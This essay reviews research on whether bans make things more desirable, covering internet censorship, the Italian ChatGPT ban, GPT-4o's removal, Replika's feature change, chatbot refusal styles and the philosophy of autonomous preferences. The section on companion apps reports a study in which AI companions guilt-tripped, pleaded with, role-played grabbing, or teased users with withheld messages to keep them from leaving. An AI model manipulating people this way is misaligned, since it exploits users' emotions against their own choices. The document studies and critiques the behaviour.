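Twitter makes an instructive comparison, because China had blocked it since 2009. By a rough estimate in the same article, internet users in Hong Kong, where Twitter was available, were about 65 times as likely to post there on a given day as those on the mainland. So few mainlanders went to any trouble for a site they had never been able to use freely, while half of Instagram's users went to some trouble for one they had. Habit predicts this, but so does reactance theory, since people can't feel robbed of a freedom they never thought they had. (The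 comparison is also a little unfair, because Instagram's users had all chosen to join it, and many people who were not on Twitter wouldn't have joined anyway.)

The block also coincided with the Hong Kong protests, which could have sent people to blocked news sites even without it. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) report in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that COVID-19 had this effect, as people followed the news closely and came across sensitive subjects unrelated to the pandemic. Some of the new interest in politics in 2014 may therefore have come from the protests rather than the loss of Instagram.

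American Prohibition, which Hobbs and Roberts cite as a possible parallel, is similarly ambiguous. Alcohol consumption fell to about 60–70% of its earlier level. Many Americans kept drinking, but one would expect that of people who already liked alcohol.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned at the end of the month. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied how Italians responded. They combined data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban, a method called synthetic control.

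On the first working day, Google searches about circumvention tools were 52 points higher than that estimate, and they averaged about 21 points higher over the working week. The points are on a relative scale from 0 to 100 and don't measure the share of Italians who searched. Use of one kind of tool rose by about 9%, and use of another hardly changed.

In terms of the list above, this is substitution, because demand rose for a means of reaching ChatGPT. An Italian programmer who used it on Friday and still wanted it on Monday had a good reason to search even if he liked it no better than before. News coverage of the ban probably contributed too. Reactance is also possible, since the ban was sudden and depended on an investigation that the company could satisfy, and Laurin's account predicts resistance to a restriction that may not last. But we can't tell from the number of searches how many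 people had come to want ChatGPT more.

The same researchers have since changed their minds about the ban's other effects. Their first version covered more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days, Italians affiliated with an organisation became about half as likely to publish a finished piece of software. The researchers thought people had probably lost time looking for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, apart from a small decline in routine tasks. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and the quality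 of their work improved.

The new results leave little support for the idea that programmers lost much time getting around the ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky now call their evidence of circumvention tentative. They also point out that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, so some may have switched to it and not missed ChatGPT much. If beginners really did better without ChatGPT, the effort people make to regain a banned tool is a poor guide to how useful it was to them. But nobody knows whether the beginners who improved were among those searching for ways around the ban.

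### Students who could read the news and didn't

In a Beijing experiment, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the reverse of a ban by offering university students free access to the uncensored internet, which had long been out of reach. Access alone didn't lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news.

In their 2018 draft, Chen and Yang report randomly assigning 1,800 students to a control group or to a group with free access to blocked websites for 18 months. Nearly half of those with access never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. For four months, some students also received small incentives to visit those sites. They kept reading more foreign news after the incentives stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended.

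Chen and Yang made blocked news easy for students to reach, but most did not read it. The students may have adapted to the censorship, they may not have known what the news was worth, or they may have had little interest in political news, blocked or not.

Lack of interest can't be the full explanation, because it wouldn't explain why a few months of incentives had a lasting effect. It may still apply to many of the students, since more than three quarters of those newly exposed did not pay in the end, although even the most expensive tools cost no more than about 25 dollars a month. A fourth possible explanation, fear of punishment, seems unlikely because, as Chen and Yang point out, reading foreign news was no safer after the incentives than before them, yet students kept doing it.

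Chen and Yang favour ignorance as the explanation for the low demand. Students who had spent time on the foreign sites trusted them more and were willing to pay more for access. In a footnote in the draft, Chen and Yang compare this with mosquito nets in Kenya, where a one-time subsidy made villagers more willing to pay for a net a year later, mostly because they had learned how useful nets are. Nobody had banned the nets, so demand for something valuable can be low even when there is no restriction to adapt to. In a research highlight from the American Economic Association, Yang concludes that people need to be told where to look.

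Adaptation is harder to rule out than this suggests. A preference formed over years might take months to reverse, and four months of reading could have reversed it as easily as it taught students the value of the news. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a research centre at Stanford, states that censorship suppresses demand for information as well as access to it. That may be true, but the experiment had no comparison group of similar students who grew up without censorship, so it shows only that demand was low and could rise.

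A cheaper test would be to offer students a free subscription to an unfamiliar foreign newspaper that China had never blocked. If they ignored it just as much, the block would not be needed to explain their lack of interest. If they read it eagerly, it would become more plausible that they had adapted to the block, but also that they had picked up a distrust of the blocked newspaper from the domestic press. La Fontaine's fox decided for himself that the grapes he couldn't reach were green, whereas students with this distrust would have got their low opinion from others.

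### Desire as well as use

Most of these researchers measured what people did rather than how much they liked the banned thing. Mazis asked women what they thought of the barred detergent, but only after the ban. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues came closest to measuring liking. They found that the average rating of banned books on Goodreads, a book review site, rose after the bans relative to the comparison titles. But the later reviewers may have been different people, and some may have given a high rating to support the author. Chen and Yang's measurement is the best of the five because they surveyed the same students repeatedly and had a randomly assigned control group, but they lifted a restriction rather than imposing one.

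To detect a forbidden fruit effect, researchers would have to ask people how much they want something before and after they lose it, and ask similar people who keep it the same questions. A minimum age for social media accounts, such as Australia's, would suit such a study well, because teenagers just below the limit lose access that teenagers just above it keep, and both groups hear the same news about it. Since people often want what they lack even when it isn't banned, the fairest comparison would be with older teenagers who have no account but could open one.

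An age limit also ends for each person on a known birthday. It is certain but not permanent, so Laurin's account predicts that people will resist it. But a fifteen-year-old with two months to wait may not think it worth resenting.

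## Studies of AI systems that refuse, withdraw or gate options

A company that runs a chatbot can suddenly restrict what millions of people can do with it. It can withdraw a model or feature, train the chatbot to refuse certain requests, or gate access, which means limiting it to people who meet a condition such as age or payment. These restrictions should suit research on forbidden fruit because the company's records show what each person did before and after. However, much of the research measures complaints, anger and time spent chatting, and people can complain about losing something without wanting it more than they did before.

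### The protest over GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people objected within hours, many using the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as a "legacy" option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August.

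Two people read every post and marked which of ten overlapping categories it fitted. Users expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or a source of comfort, in 402 posts (27%). They described relying on it, mostly for work, in 192 (13%), and did both in 93. More than half of the posts fitted no category.

Lai then examined whether users who wrote about losing a choice protested in a particular way. A program searched the posts for set phrases and scored each post's language about lost choice from 0 (none) to 3 (words such as "forced" or "imposed"). It also marked posts that appealed to rights or consent, and posts about grief, friendship or betrayal.

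| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Appealed to rights | Expressed grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all or only indirectly (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai concludes that the coercive removal of choice was a key catalyst in turning private grievances into collective protest. The article makes a more cautious claim elsewhere, and the figures support only that one. The jump to 51.6% comes from 16 of 31 posts, so the true share could plausibly be between about 35% and 68%. That range assumes that 31 different people wrote the posts, but all the posts in the study came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them.

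Lai also noticed the connection between choice and rights while reading these posts and then tested it on the same posts, so it needs confirming on new ones. The connection is unsurprising. Although the program used separate lists of phrases for coercion and for rights, someone who feels that a company has forced something on her is already close to complaining about her rights.

This evidence doesn't show whether anyone came to want GPT-4o more. People who used the hashtag mostly wanted the model back, but nobody had asked them in July how much they liked it, so those who praised it in August may have liked it just as much a month earlier, when they had no reason to say so. The protest fits well with Laurin's account, in which people resist restrictions that might still fail, because OpenAI could reverse its decision and soon did. But there was no comparison group for whom the removal was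 final.

OpenAI could use its own records to compare how much the same people used GPT-4o before its removal and after its return. Heavier use afterwards might reflect lingering reactance, but it might also come from people who expected to lose the model again and wanted to finish projects such as novels first.

### Reactance, grief and fair complaints

Someone who protests when a company withdraws a model may resent losing the choice, may be grieving, or may be right that the replacement is worse. In principle, each case has a different remedy. A user who resents losing the choice should calm down once she has it back, even if she then hardly uses the old model. A user who is grieving should be satisfied only by the return of the old model. A user who objects to the quality of GPT-5 should be satisfied with any replacement that works as well as GPT-4o did.

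The #Keep4o posts include all of these complaints. One user found GPT-5 less creative, another wrote "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and a third felt that their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. One person could easily hold all three views, so sorting posts by their wording can't show how much each view contributed.

Research on Replika, a companion app, goes further. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, which blocked ChatGPT two months later, ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, in every country, and companions that had flirted with their users began telling them "let's change the subject".

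*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the removal with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Total posts quadrupled, so the negative share rose less steeply, from about 25% to 38%. The share did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a later update that added a feature.

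Some of the posts clearly expressed grief. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad and judged that 65 were. In 60 of the 100, the user connected the sadness to changes in the companion, and in 40 to losing it. The number of posts with phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63.

People can grieve a loss that no restriction caused. Losing years of saved conversations hurts just as much when a server fails as when a regulator steps in. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of companions that people lost during a regulatory change in China, notes that when online services close, users may lose routines, personal archives and communities. It also describes Replika users who still had their account and their companion but felt that it was no longer the same one.

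The Reddit posts don't measure how much people valued erotic role-play before and after they lost it. Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321, but a refund request reflects what the user thinks of the app that remains. Replika's users resemble the Miami women in this respect, who thought poorly of their new detergent. Replika's users also had a fair complaint, because the company had taken away something that subscribers paid for. That was reason enough to want a refund, though reactance may have made them angrier.

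### An imagined update

An experiment by the same team helps separate grief from the effect of being unable to return to the original version. The researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left the companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in deep conversations. Half of the scenarios also offered users a return to the original version. The table shows how much people expected to mourn the original companion, on a 100-point scale.

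| The companion after the update | No way back | Users could return to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When people couldn't return to the original companion, they expected to mourn one that had turned cold about 42 points more than one that hadn't changed. When they could return to it, the difference was still about 23 points, more than half as large. Reactance could explain the decrease, but so could grief, because a person who can recover her companion has less to mourn.

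People were reacting to an imagined update, and some may have doubted that the restored companion would be the same. The top row suggests such doubts, because when the companion hadn't changed, people expected to mourn more if they were offered a way back. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer may have made them wonder whether something had changed.

A further experiment, with 302 users, shows that people can expect to mourn an old version of their companion even if they think the new one is better. Users who imagined that an update had improved their companion's grasp of language expected to mourn the original somewhat more than those whose companion hadn't changed (21.4 points against 13.9). Expected mourning was 40.0 among users who imagined that their companion could now hold thousands of conversations at once and was in love with over 600 other users. Both groups with an updated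 companion rated the new version as more capable.

A user might reasonably consider the popular companion a worse partner, whatever its technical merits, so that version doesn't separate grief from complaints about quality very well. The version with the improved grasp of language separates them better, though its effect was small. Neither experiment measured how much people wanted the lost feature itself. A user may long for her old companion only as much as she enjoyed it before, in which case the update has caused grief but no forbidden fruit effect.

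### How a chatbot declines

Refusals should be easier to study because researchers can assign them at random. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each rate eight chatbot answers to ambiguous requests, such as one for classic jokes. The researchers assigned each request either an innocent motive (collecting jokes for a coffee-table book) or a malicious one (finding jokes to turn against particular groups).

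The chatbot complied fully with half of the requests. For the rest, it used one of four strategies:

| Strategy | What the user received |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A short statement that the chatbot can't answer |
| Refusal with an explanation | A statement that it can't help, and why |
| Redirection | A refusal and an offer of safer, related information |
| Partial compliance | Vague, general information, with no mention of a refusal |

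People rated each answer on several seven-point scales, including satisfaction, helpfulness and frustration. They liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came second, and reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. Whether the answer matched people's expectations mattered most, while their motive made almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that the models seldom used partial compliance by default.

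Partial compliance is hardly a refusal, so its effects don't show that tactful refusals cause less reactance. It gives people some of the information they asked for, which leaves them less to complain about. It also hides the restriction. A user who gets three bland paragraphs about humour may think that the chatbot is bad at jokes, and so not resent a restriction she hasn't noticed.

The frustration scale doesn't show whether participants believed that anyone had interfered with their freedom, because it covered feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed. A person whose search engine crashes might feel all three without believing that.

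Zheng and colleagues also did not measure whether a refusal made anyone want the information more. This would have been hard in their experiment, because participants chose topics that interested them but the researchers assigned their requests and motives. A study could instead let people bring their own requests, with the chatbot refusing some people and reporting a technical fault to others. Neither group would get an answer, so any difference in how long they then searched for it elsewhere would come from the refusal. The refusal might still suggest that the information is dangerous or exciting, so it would help to use requests where people already know roughly what the answer contains, such as a recipe they have cooked before and lost.

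### Advice from a chatbot

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured reactance more directly, but in response to advice. They asked 158 people to imagine planning to ignore a recommendation, for example by ordering fast food despite high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot about the plan, and the chatbot tried to correct it. Everyone did this twice, once with a plan that mainly affected themselves and once with a plan that affected society, such as flying or not voting.

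The direct chatbot told people what they should and shouldn't do. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage: it let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, as in "less necessary—I mean—a large TV". The first four rows of the table are average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, and the last two are classifications of what people wrote about their plans.

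| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| The advice didn't affect their plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| They would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot provoked the least anger and persuaded the most people. Cox and colleagues argue that it also had a drawback, because many participants called it bland, generic or boring, whereas some who met the third chatbot compared it to a sarcastic friend. The evidence for this trade-off between reactance and engagement comes mainly from written comments and the surprise ratings. The three styles didn't differ significantly in how far people said the messages had grabbed their attention and made them stop and think. So a dull message may be no easier to ignore than a lively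 one, at least the first time. Boredom might matter more to someone who hears from the same polite chatbot every evening.

One participant came close to describing forbidden fruit. The direct chatbot had advised against staying up for a television programme, and the participant wrote that this "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the chatbot was right. Several others also wanted to rebel against it. The participants were only imagining the evening, and wanting to spite a chatbot may not make the programme more enjoyable. But this participant did report wanting to watch it, which the anger ratings don't measure.

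The percentages don't show that direct advice generally backfires, because every group received advice. Even with the direct chatbot, 11% of answers indicated a change of plan. The styles may also have differed in more than tone. In the published examples, the polite chatbot sometimes gave a reason, such as that vegetables are healthier, while the direct one just gave an order. Those reasons could explain some of the polite chatbot's success.

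None of the chatbots could stop anyone from ignoring its advice, so this experiment belongs with the granola bar recommendations rather than with refusals. A chatbot that says "you should not eat a burger" leaves the burger available, while one that declines to order it takes an option away. People may forgive a blunt refusal that saves them time more readily than a blunt lecture.

### Companions that don't want users to leave

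A companion app can also try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first examined how six popular apps responded to 200 goodbyes each. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained emotional manipulation, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

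In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell. They could leave at once or carry on for up to ten more minutes. The companion's reply came from one of the categories in the table. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read one of these replies in a short exchange with a fictional app, and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply was a little cooler in this version.)

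| The companion's reply | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Inclined to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| A complaint about leaving without giving an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
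| A plea not to leave because it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did, but they didn't necessarily want to stay. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once more, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed to be polite. One person offered to talk again after eight in the evening, even though the companion had just role-played seizing them by the arm.

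De Freitas and colleagues treat anger as a sign of reactance. They found that anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after a manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer. They suggest that angry users told the companion off and then left. This is plausible, but people rated their anger only after the conversation ended, so someone who had spent two minutes arguing with the chatbot may have remembered being angrier at the start than she was.

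If reactance was at work, people felt that their freedom to leave was threatened, so they should have wanted to leave more. The ratings in the last column are the experiments' closest measure of this. People were much more inclined to quit after the companion had grabbed the user's arm, and almost as much so after it had begged. Forbidden fruit predicts a change in this direction, with leaving as the barred option.

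A simpler explanation for the same ratings is that a companion that begs or grabs is unpleasant, and it makes sense to stop using an unpleasant app. One could test this by comparing these replies with an equally unpleasant one that doesn't try to keep the user, such as "Fine, you were boring anyway". If people were just as keen to quit after that, the attempt to hold them back would not explain the ratings. Also, the companion tried only to stop users from ending one conversation, which is a different option from quitting the app for good.

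### Holding back information

The companion's most effective reply was that it wanted to say one more thing, with no begging or threats. People who read this sent about sixteen times as many further messages as those who got a neutral goodbye. Everyone in this group whose conversation the researchers read showed curiosity, often by asking what the companion wanted to say.

De Freitas and colleagues repeated this comparison with 1,160 people, after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. They measured curiosity with statements such as "I wanted to learn what the chatbot would say next" and enjoyment with statements about how much fun it would be to continue. Both scales had a maximum of 100.

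| | Neutral goodbye | Hint of one more thing |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity after 5 minutes | 50.4 | 68.4 |
| Curiosity after 15 minutes | 52.5 | 67.7 |
| Expected enjoyment after 5 minutes | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Expected enjoyment after 15 minutes | 57.7 | 56.8 |

Curiosity rose by 15 to 18 points, but expected enjoyment barely changed. A person can therefore become more eager to hear something without expecting to enjoy it more. The cookie experiment found a similar gap between wanting the cookies and liking their taste.

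This result is weak evidence that withholding something makes people want it. People who got a neutral goodbye had no reason to think there was anything left to hear, so the hint may have worked by telling people that a secret existed, rather than by withholding it. The secret was also barely out of reach, because typing "what is it?" was enough to get a reply, so the two groups hardly differed in what they could have. The experiment would need another group in which the companion told people the secret straight away and then left them free to ask for more.

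### Access for some people only

The hint works a little like a gate, since only those who stay hear the rest. Other gates depend on who the user is. In March 2023, Replika restored erotic role-play only for people who had signed up before 1 February. In one #Keep4o post, a user with a team account complained of having no access to GPT-4o.

Neither Lai nor De Freitas and colleagues compared people on the two sides of such a gate. The Reddit posts about Replika end in February, before the company restored the feature for anyone. Comparing people who joined on 31 January with those who joined on 1 February could in principle be useful, because the two groups were presumably much alike and had the feature for a few days at most, but only the earlier group got it back. People who joined in April never had the feature, so they had no such freedom to lose.

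That last point applies to new AI models too. If a developer gives a model only to vetted specialists, most people lose nothing they had. But subscribers who are used to getting each new model on the first day might react as if the company had taken the model away.

Restricting access to an AI model can also give people information about it. If a developer says it is limiting access because the model is unusually capable, people who learn this have good reason to be more interested in it. They would have the same reason if the developer announced the capabilities and released the model to everyone.

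Gates usually leave people some hope of getting access, so on Laurin's account they should provoke more resistance than a permanent ban. Brehm's theory about difficult goals predicts that the model will appeal most to applicants who still have a form to fill in, and less once they have submitted it and can only wait. Counting applications can't test this, or even show whether demand rose, because many people will join a free waiting list for something they don't want much.

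A developer with more applicants than places could run a better test by assigning access at random. It would let some applicants use the model whenever they liked, tell others to wait and reject the rest, then ask all of them how much they wanted to use it. The developer would have to ask before anyone had tried the model, because a disappointing first conversation could make people want it less, regardless of any effect of restricting access. The rejected applicants could then be compared with those who had been given immediate access.

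## Whether these preferences are a person's own

Suppose a developer ran such a trial, and the applicants it rejected wanted the model more than those it accepted, which would be a case of forbidden fruit. Is the rejected applicants' extra desire their own, or just an effect of the refusal? Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, which Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision.

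A preference can be a person's own even if something outside the person caused it. Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that presumably nobody creates any of their preferences entirely by themselves, yet some preferences are autonomous. A woman may love the harp because her aunt played it, and nobody would call her taste alien to her. A test of autonomy therefore has to identify which causes undermine autonomy. Philosophers mostly devised their tests with the fox in mind and rarely discuss forbidden fruit, so verdicts on it have to be inferred from those tests.

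### Neither conformist nor anticonformist

Elster's standard is independence, meaning that what people want should not depend on what they can get. An autonomous person, in his view, is neither a conformist nor an anticonformist. A man who wears the opposite of whatever his neighbours wear depends on their choices as much as a man who copies them.

Sour grapes, sweet lemons and forbidden fruit all fail this standard, because in each case the person would have had a different preference with different options. This follows from the definitions, so no experiment could show otherwise. If a headteacher could have prevented a teenager's longing for a banned novel by leaving it on the shelf, he has as much influence over her as over the pupils who lost interest when he banned it, though she may see her longing as a sign of independence.

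The standard seems too strict. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) cites Martha Nussbaum's example of people who wished as children that they could fly and later accepted that they can't. Their preferences adapted to what is possible, and they are better off for it. It would be odd to tell such an adult that she has lost touch with her true desires. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (Sandven, 1999) rejects outright Elster's claim that autonomy and rationality are incompatible with adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve, and attributes it to a defective conception of human experience.

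Elster also approves of character planning, an exception that is hard to reconcile with independence. Breakey quotes him endorsing the doctrine that freedom includes being able to embrace the inevitable. Yet if a Stoic trains himself to want only what he can have, his desires depend on his opportunities as much as the fox's do. The difference must lie in how the desires came to depend on opportunities.

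Colburn finds several accounts of that difference in Elster and objects to each. Elster describes the fox's change of mind as purely causal, but the Stoic's character planning also works by cause and effect. Elster also says that the fox's change happens behind his back, but so does getting hungry or sleepy, and a view of autonomy that ruled out eating from hunger would be too strict. The remaining account is that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas the Stoic's come from his preferences about what to prefer. This account is more promising and has become a test in its own right.

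Colburn's underlying objection is that Elster never says what autonomy is. Elster considers defining autonomous desires as those that people have deliberately chosen or acquired, but rejects this and treats autonomy as "a mere residual", whatever remains after removing the desires that irrational mechanisms have shaped. That is circular if a mechanism is called bad because it undermines autonomy. Intuition may be enough in the fox's case, since most people agree that something has gone wrong with him. Intuitions about the teenager are less settled, and a list of bad mechanisms doesn't help someone decide whether defiance belongs on it.

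### When a restriction reverses a ranking

Elster also tentatively suggests a formal condition that doesn't require a definition of autonomy. As Mongin reports it, a person who strictly prefers option *x* to option *y* under one feasible set must not strictly prefer *y* to *x* under another. A change in the feasible set may still make her indifferent between them, or give her a preference where she was indifferent before.

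The holidaymaker rated three cottages before the agency withdrew her favourite, A, and assigned her B. Sour grapes would lower her rating of A below B, and sweet lemons would raise her rating of B above A. Both violate the condition because they reverse her ranking of the two cottages. Forbidden fruit would only strengthen her preference for A over B, so it meets the condition, although her ratings change as much as in the other two cases.

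Whether a change in preference meets the condition depends on where the option started and how far it moved. If A had started just below another cottage, its rise would have violated the condition. A case of sour grapes mild enough to leave A in first place would have met it.

One could reply that the condition covers every option a person can rank, not just the three a researcher asked about. If she can imagine enough cottages, some will rank between any two options, and any change in how much she likes A will move it past one of them. This reply works for every option except her favourite. Nothing ranks above that, so a ban on it can make her want it desperately without reversing any of her preferences. This is a serious weakness in the condition, because people presumably mind losing their favourites most.

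Another of Elster's criteria would class forbidden-fruit preferences as autonomous even more readily. It creates a presumption of autonomy when a person's favourite among all the options is not one she can have. This is a sensible check for adaptation, since somebody who still prefers the unattainable has clearly not adapted to doing without it, but it cannot detect counteradaptive preferences, because preferring the unattainable is their symptom. Mongin notes that the two criteria can also conflict. In Elster's example of the industrial revolution, people come to prefer a fairer industrial society that is out of reach, which counts as evidence of autonomy even though the reversal in their ranking of the old society and the new one counts against it.

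The condition also rules out some harmless changes. A child who infers from a ban that the pond is deep may come to prefer the garden. This reverses her ranking, although she has only learned something.

A reversal also doesn't show which of the two rankings is the person's own. A man who grows up under censorship may prefer the official newspaper, then prefer a foreign one after the censorship ends. His reversal breaks the condition, but the later preference may be the one he would have had all along without censorship.

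### Wanting to want it

People have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't. Harry Frankfurt proposed, and Gerald Dworkin developed, the view that a desire is autonomous if the person endorses it at this higher level, or would on reflection. Colburn considers whether Elster could use this view to argue that adaptive preferences are bad because people would disown them if they thought about them.

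Many people wouldn't. Enoch observes that even while the fox still wants the grapes, he may wish he could stop wanting them, so going off them gives him the desire he hoped to have. Enoch also describes a teenager who would most like to compose great music but finds that she isn't talented enough. She becomes a philosopher and comes to prefer philosophy even to the musical career she couldn't have. (If she merely preferred philosophy to law, as she always had, she would just be taking the best option left, and her preferences wouldn't have adapted.) She may be perfectly happy with her new preference. Sour grapes and sweet lemons probably pass this test often, since both make life more comfortable.

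People differ more in how they regard forbidden-fruit preferences. The teenager with the novel may be proud of her rebelliousness. A driver who notices that news of a possible phone ban has made him want to text may wish it hadn't. How common each attitude is depends partly on why a ban makes an option more appealing. Schumpe and Leander expect a ban to tempt people who care about complying, and the same concern makes these people the most likely to disown the temptation. Brehm's theory predicts that a ban will also tempt people who don't care about complying, and they have little reason to disown the temptation.

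The test has a well-known weakness, which Colburn illustrates with a case from Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to desire an oppressive degree of obedience to her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but just as strongly wishes she had no such disobedient desires. By the endorsement test, her reluctance to wash up is alien to her and her wish to be obedient is her own. Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she left the dishes unwashed and revised that wish. Colburn adds that the wish could itself be an adaptive preference, formed because a chauvinistic society offers so little to an independent-minded woman.

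A desire for forbidden fruit can have the same structure as Friedman's housework case. An urge to do something forbidden is sometimes the first sign that a person doesn't really accept a rule she has learned to approve of. At other times it is only a passing impulse that she is right to ignore. Her higher-order preference opposes the urge in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

A person may also have no inner conflict about such a preference. Enoch imagines a woman in a patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and who endorses this without reservation. He thinks her complete endorsement makes her less autonomous, not more. A follower of Frankfurt could reply that if no part of her objects, she has no suppressed self whose wishes the preference violates. Enoch finds this reply unpleasant to accept, since it would mean that her oppression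 was completely successful, and he prefers to look for a different test.

### Reasons that a person cannot admit

Colburn keeps the endorsement requirement but adds one about where the preference came from. To decide for herself what is valuable, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflected on them, whether or not she ever does. Someone who works on a cure for cancer but could have been a concert pianist may never have compared the two careers, yet she could explain her choice if asked. She must also be independent, and Colburn argues that covert influence destroys independence.

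An influence is covert if it could not explain the preference once the person knew about it. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. In the interval, people want ice cream and think this is because it is delicious. If somebody tells them about the adverts, they may still want it, but the adverts can no longer explain a sincere preference. Either they have other reasons, such as liking ice cream anyway, or they now regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

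A cause can be unconscious without being covert. A woman who skipped lunch may be irritable and longing for a sandwich without realising why. When she works it out, she is still hungry for the same reason.

If the fox discovered his reason, he would have to say, "I think those grapes are sour only because I can't reach them," and nobody who admitted that could go on thinking so. But the Stoic can tell everyone why he has stopped wanting a villa. Colburn concludes that adaptive preference formation is always covert and character planning never is, which gives Elster the clear distinction he lacked.

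"Always" seems too strong. It is right for La Fontaine's fox, whose opinion of the grapes is a belief and needs some evidence. It is less convincing for the other fox, who simply stops wanting grapes. He could say, "I went off them when I realised I would never get any," and still not want them. Breakey describes similar cases, in which people get over a hopeless infatuation, often without deliberately setting out to. Colburn could exclude such cases by requiring in his definition that the change be unconscious, but by his own account unconscious causes are harmless unless they are also covert.

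The same distinction applies to sweet lemons. A shopper can admit that she came to like lemons because she was stuck with them, and still enjoy them just as much. But if she has convinced herself that lemons are the finest of all fruits, and her only reason for thinking so is that she is stuck with them, her preference is no more her own than the fox's.

Experiments could test some of this. Gilbert and Ebert found that people don't foresee growing fonder of a poster they have to keep. This suggests that the cause is usually hidden, but not that it has to be. A researcher could tell half of the students who had to keep their posters about the effect, tell the other half something irrelevant, and ask everyone to rank the posters again. If only the students who knew about the effect ranked their chosen posters lower than before, the influence was covert. If the rankings didn't change, the result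 would be harder to interpret, because students might have found new reasons for liking their posters, as some of the cinema audience might with ice cream.

### "Because you told me not to"

Colburn mentions counteradaptive preferences only as one of the things Elster distinguishes from sour grapes, and does not apply his test to them. Applying it to forbidden fruit divides the cases into two groups.

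Unlike the fox who disparaged the grapes he couldn't reach, some people value a thing more because they can't have it. A teenager who has never read a page of a banned novel may be convinced it is a masterpiece only because she can't have it. She couldn't admit this and keep the opinion, so the influence is covert. The same may be true of the mothers in Miami who rated phosphate detergent highly for whiteness and stain removal after the county had banned it. If the ban did raise their ratings, they could hardly have acknowledged it as the reason.

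Other people say, "I want it because you forbade it," and go on wanting it. The participant who wanted to watch television to spite a chatbot wrote the reason down. That preference is not covert, because it doesn't depend on hiding its cause. The fox could not be as open about the grapes, because admitting "I despise them because I can't have them" would undermine his contempt.

Defiance can be a reason for wanting an unavailable option only if somebody has restricted it. A man who wants strawberries in December merely because they are out of season may cheerfully admit it, but that is a cause of his craving and not much of a reason for it. When a person imposes the restriction, wanting the option can express a refusal to take that person's orders, a reason others can understand even if they think it childish.

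Suppose a school uses reverse psychology to get its pupils to read Dickens by pretending to ban him. Pupils who read *Bleak House* under the desk will give the ban as their reason and will feel just as defiant as pupils facing a real ban. But the full explanation is that the school planned this reaction, and the plan works only while the pupils don't know about it. Their desire therefore fails the test, although the same desire would pass if the ban were sincere.

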